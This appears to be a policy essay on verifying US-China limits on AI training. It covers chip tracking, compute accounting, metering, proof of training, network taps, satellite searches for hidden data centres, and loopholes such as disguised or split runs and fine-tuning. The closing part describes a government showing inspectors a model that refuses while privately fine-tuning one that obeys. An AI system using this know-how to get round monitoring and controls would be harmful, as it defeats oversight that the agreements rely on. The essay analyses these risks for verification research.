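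The chip industry is divided over whether location signals are practical. Its trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him the company could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account.

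The bill may also be weaker than its purpose suggests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and "periodic" inspections would satisfy it. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that an owner who can predict an inspection can prepare for it. The objection is sound however lawyers interpret the wording, because the owner could borrow chips for the day of the count.

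In early December 2026, Congress was close to adding chip controls to its defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to attach three export bills (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). One would stop Nvidia from selling China its Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months.

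Tracking exports is a one-sided form of verification because it would help the United States find American chips abroad but give China no information about the chips in American data centres. It also wouldn't cover chips that China makes for itself. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described a "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence, as Chinese companies try to develop their own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

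### Finding out what the chips computed

To show that no forbidden run took place, a state has to account for nearly everything its chips did. A data centre with 20,000 chips has 175 million chip-hours a year, and a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations needs 4% of them, so the owner has to explain at least 96% of the chips' time. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting". If there are several data centres, inspectors have to add up the unexplained hours from all of them, in case the owner split one run between sites.

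On-chip metering would count the operations that each chip performs. H100s already contain counters, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a hostile owner. A stronger design would spread 10,000 tiny security blocks across the chip, each of which would let part of the chip work only until its usage allowance ran out. The blocks would take up about half a percent of an H100's transistors, but no working prototype exists. A meter also gives only a total, which could come from one forbidden run or from thousands of permitted jobs.

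Proof of training deals with that gap for the runs a state declares. The developer saves the model's weights at intervals and records which data it used in between. Inspectors repeat the training for a random sample of intervals, starting from the saved weights, and check that they arrive at the next saved weights. They need the developer's code, data and weights, so they would have to work in a small data centre that both states had secured against leaks. The cryptographic proofs described earlier could keep these secret, but they are far too slow to cover a whole run.

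Inspectors could also monitor the traffic between chips. Chips that train a large model together exchange huge amounts of data, while a model answering questions sends out little more than text. A device that both states have examined could copy the traffic and compare it with the declared work. Alternatively, the agreement could limit the traffic. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and slow ones to the outside. This would be enough for answering questions but not for efficient training across groups.

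The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A second processor would sit beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure and monitor all instructions and data going in or out. It could count operations, record fingerprints of the training data, and block work that breaks the rules. If someone forced the enclosure open, the device would erase its keys or permanently disable the chip.

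| Mechanism | What it can prove | What it reveals | How it can fail | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who received each new chip | Purchases and stocks | Older and smuggled chips are missing | Feasible soon |
| Location check | That a chip is within a certain distance of a server | Rough location | Someone extracts the chip's key | Feasible soon in software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research |
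| On-chip metering | How many operations a chip performed | Little else | Tampering; the total doesn't identify the job | Needs research |
| Proof of training | That declared training produced a declared model | Code, data and weights, unless the check runs in a trusted data centre | Data or code built to fool a partial rerun; undeclared runs leave no record to check | Needs research |
| Network monitoring | That traffic fits the declared work | Possibly all of the traffic | Training methods that need little communication | Needs development |
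| FlexHEG | That a chip kept to a rule | Ideally only the verdict | Physical attack, or a flaw in the second processor | Needs research |

Simpler signals such as power use are available now. Ansari reports that software examining power, network use and chip activity recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But those tests took place in cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically measured how well the software works when an operator disguises training as something else.

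Many of today's chips also support attestation, which means they can produce a signed record of what they ran. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, discussed this in Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*. Attestation only helps if the chip's user wants to prove something. A signed record shows that a permitted job ran on a chip, but a state planning to cheat will not produce records of the jobs it wants to hide.

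Security features built into a chip require trust in whoever designed it. China would have to rely on security features from Nvidia, and the United States on features from Chinese chipmakers. External devices avoid part of this problem because both sides can take samples apart. But they involve the transparency-security trade-off, since the traffic that proves compliance may also contain a laboratory's secrets.

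Ansari thinks the hardware can be breakable as long as each attack leaves traces that inspectors can find later. A state with a specialized laboratory can probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but doing this to thousands, one at a time, would be impractical. A back door added at the factory is a greater danger because it would affect every chip in the production run.

Some versions of this hardware would enforce agreements as well as check compliance. Chips could require a licence that expires, and fall to 1% of their normal speed without it. If large training runs needed cryptographic approval from both governments, the chips would provide commitment as well as verification, because neither state could start one alone. But each government could then stall the other's AI industry. Ansari knows of no prototype and rates the idea as speculative.

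### Searching for hidden data centres

All the devices described so far have to be in or near the chips they monitor. In an undeclared warehouse, inspectors have installed nothing.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100s or the equivalent, if nobody is hiding them. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or water-cooled plant, which look out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. One program for recognizing data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

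Electricity records have the same weakness. Worldwide, there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Near the lower threshold, their power use also resembles that of millions of ordinary businesses. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out that a state deliberately concealing its sites could hide one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Their figure for satellites comes from a single study of public images, so intelligence agencies may do better.

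People are another source of evidence. If each person who knows about a secret run independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, a project known to 200 people has an 87% chance of exposure, and one known to 20 has an 18% chance. So small sites are harder to find this way too, and AI agents that take over technical work will reduce the number of people who have to know.

### How soon could this work?

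The main studies disagree less than they seem to. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues found that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, though some of those are agreements to pool resources or share knowledge. For rules about what data centres compute, including the sample rule here, they rated verification as impossible today and possible after five years of serious effort. Their plan requires special-purpose hardware in data centres and a jointly checked facility that can analyse sensitive records without exposing them.

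*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks, each of which might eventually be enough by itself: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three rely on people and could start with little preparation. The first three are technical, and a state that wanted to cheat could probably get around them until engineers solve a long list of problems.

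Using several layers helps only if they fail independently and all apply to the violation. If each of the six had a 30% chance of catching a violation, together they would have an 88% chance. But a hidden site has no taps or power meters, and its chips may be too old to have the right security features. With only the three layers that rely on people, the chance falls to 66%. That would still deter a state from cheating in the basic Prisoner's Dilemma, but not if it expected to gain nearly everything from an AI race.

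Ansari rated 20 mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most, including metering and proof of training, are still at the research stage. Ansari cites an estimate that metering and similar functions would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to reach enough of the world's chips. The total, five and a half to eight years, is close to the Oxford estimate. Ansari is more worried about the delay, because these plans rely on a handful of companies making the chips, and China is working to end its dependence on them.

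FlexHEG might arrive sooner. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then attach it to existing chips. FlexHEG's designers are confident that some variant will work, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and say strong physical protection could take several years.

States that wanted an agreement sooner could rely on inspectors and cameras. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology, and that where inspectors still can't tell what a data centre is doing, states could restrict its connections so that it can't be used for training. Koopmanschap and Barten go further and would have the operator switch off any chips that inspectors can't verify, with continuous checks that they stay off. This would be effective, but it would also stop permitted work. I therefore think states will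 realistically have to choose between intrusive checks and weak ones for the next few years, at least for declared data centres.

### When less computation is enough

A limit on computation is useful only while dangerous capabilities require a lot of it. Suppose better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. Over five and a half years, the shortest time in which metering could become widespread, the requirement would fall by a factor of about 420. A model that now takes 290 days to train on 100,000 chips would then take about ten weeks on 1,000 chips. The states could keep lowering the limit to match, but they would soon be banning training runs too small for satellites to find.

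Harack and colleagues designed their scheme on the pessimistic assumption that algorithms will progress quickly. Because they also assumed that developers will be able to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency, the scheme covers small data centres as well as large ones. This protects the agreement against a state that splits a training run among its declared sites, but gives less protection against undeclared sites, which are harder to find when they are smaller.

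Distributed training is already practical on a modest scale. According to Ansari, companies have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. One project, INTELLECT-1, synchronized its sites only once every 38 minutes.

A limit on network traffic that looks strict may not stop training that synchronizes rarely. The US government once asked for comments on a limit of one gigabyte per second for communication outside an approved group of chips. If a model has 100 billion parameters and each update takes two bytes per parameter, an update is 200 gigabytes and takes more than three minutes to send at that speed. That is far too slow for training that synchronizes every few seconds, but training that synchronizes only every 38 minutes needs less than a tenth of the permitted speed. It isn't clear that models trained this way can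 match the best ones.

A developer could also hide a large training run by reporting it as many smaller ones. BLOOM, a language model from 2022, took about 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, which a developer could in theory report as 58 separate jobs of 10<sup>22</sup>. Cloud companies that don't share information with each other would have trouble noticing. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking individual chips to looking for suspicious buildings.

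Capabilities that a model gains after its main training are even harder to cover. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new material, usually takes less than 1% of the original computation. For a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations, that is at most 10<sup>23</sup>, or a month's work for the hundred chips in a shipping container. A developer can also train a small model to imitate a large one, or let a model spend more computation on each answer. Imitation requires a large model to copy, so a limit on large training runs would still slow down a state without one, but it would do little once someone had published the weights of a powerful model.

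### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Political interest has grown. In the Center for Humane Technology interview, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all supported having the *option* of a global slowdown. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", whose name uses the Trump administration's preferred term for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

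The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US and China have agreed on modest measures. They plan to share methods for testing models and to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. The channel depends on each side reporting its own incidents, so it isn't verification in the sense used here.

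When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed, according to Bessent, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This promise falls in the area Harack and colleagues consider hardest to check, rules for AI-enabled weapons. They rate the verifiability of such rules as "very limited" today and "limited" even after five years of work. Inspectors can't tell from counting chips whether an officer approved a strike. Neither government had announced a limit on AI training or a plan for checking one, though the leaders were due to meet again in mid-December.

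### From how chips are used to what a system will do

Even with flawless monitoring, a state would learn only how its rival's chips are used. An AI system deciding whether to cooperate with another needs to know how the other will behave. Baker and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in agreements between states. Inspectors may confirm that a model used fewer operations than the limit, or scored below some level on a test of dangerous abilities, but somebody still has to show that such a model is safe.

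A rival could prove that its answers came from the agreed model while a second system makes its real decisions. Monitoring chips helps against this, because the second system has fewer places to run if inspectors can account for nearly all of the rival's chips. The same accounting would help two AI systems that want to build a joint successor.

The difficulty is that Baker and colleagues designed their checks for thousands of chips working for months, while a system that only has to decide whether to keep a promise could run on a handful of chips for a few minutes.

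Scher and Thiergart also describe using protected hardware to confirm that the model a state deploys is the one that inspectors tested. The inspectors would still have to know about every deployed copy, and the check would not reveal problems that the tests had missed.

Scher and Thiergart's most direct suggestion is for states to agree on how their AI systems should behave, for example that the systems should refuse to help break international agreements. In 2024 they thought developers could probably build this behaviour into the systems of the time after a few years of research, but that doing so might be extremely difficult for much more capable systems. If it worked, a government could not use its own AI workforce to carry out a secret training run.

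The other state would need evidence that this training was still in place. A government could let inspectors test a model that refuses, then fine-tune a private copy that obeys. The fine-tuning would probably take far less computation than the original training, so chip monitoring is likely to miss the change that matters most for cooperation.
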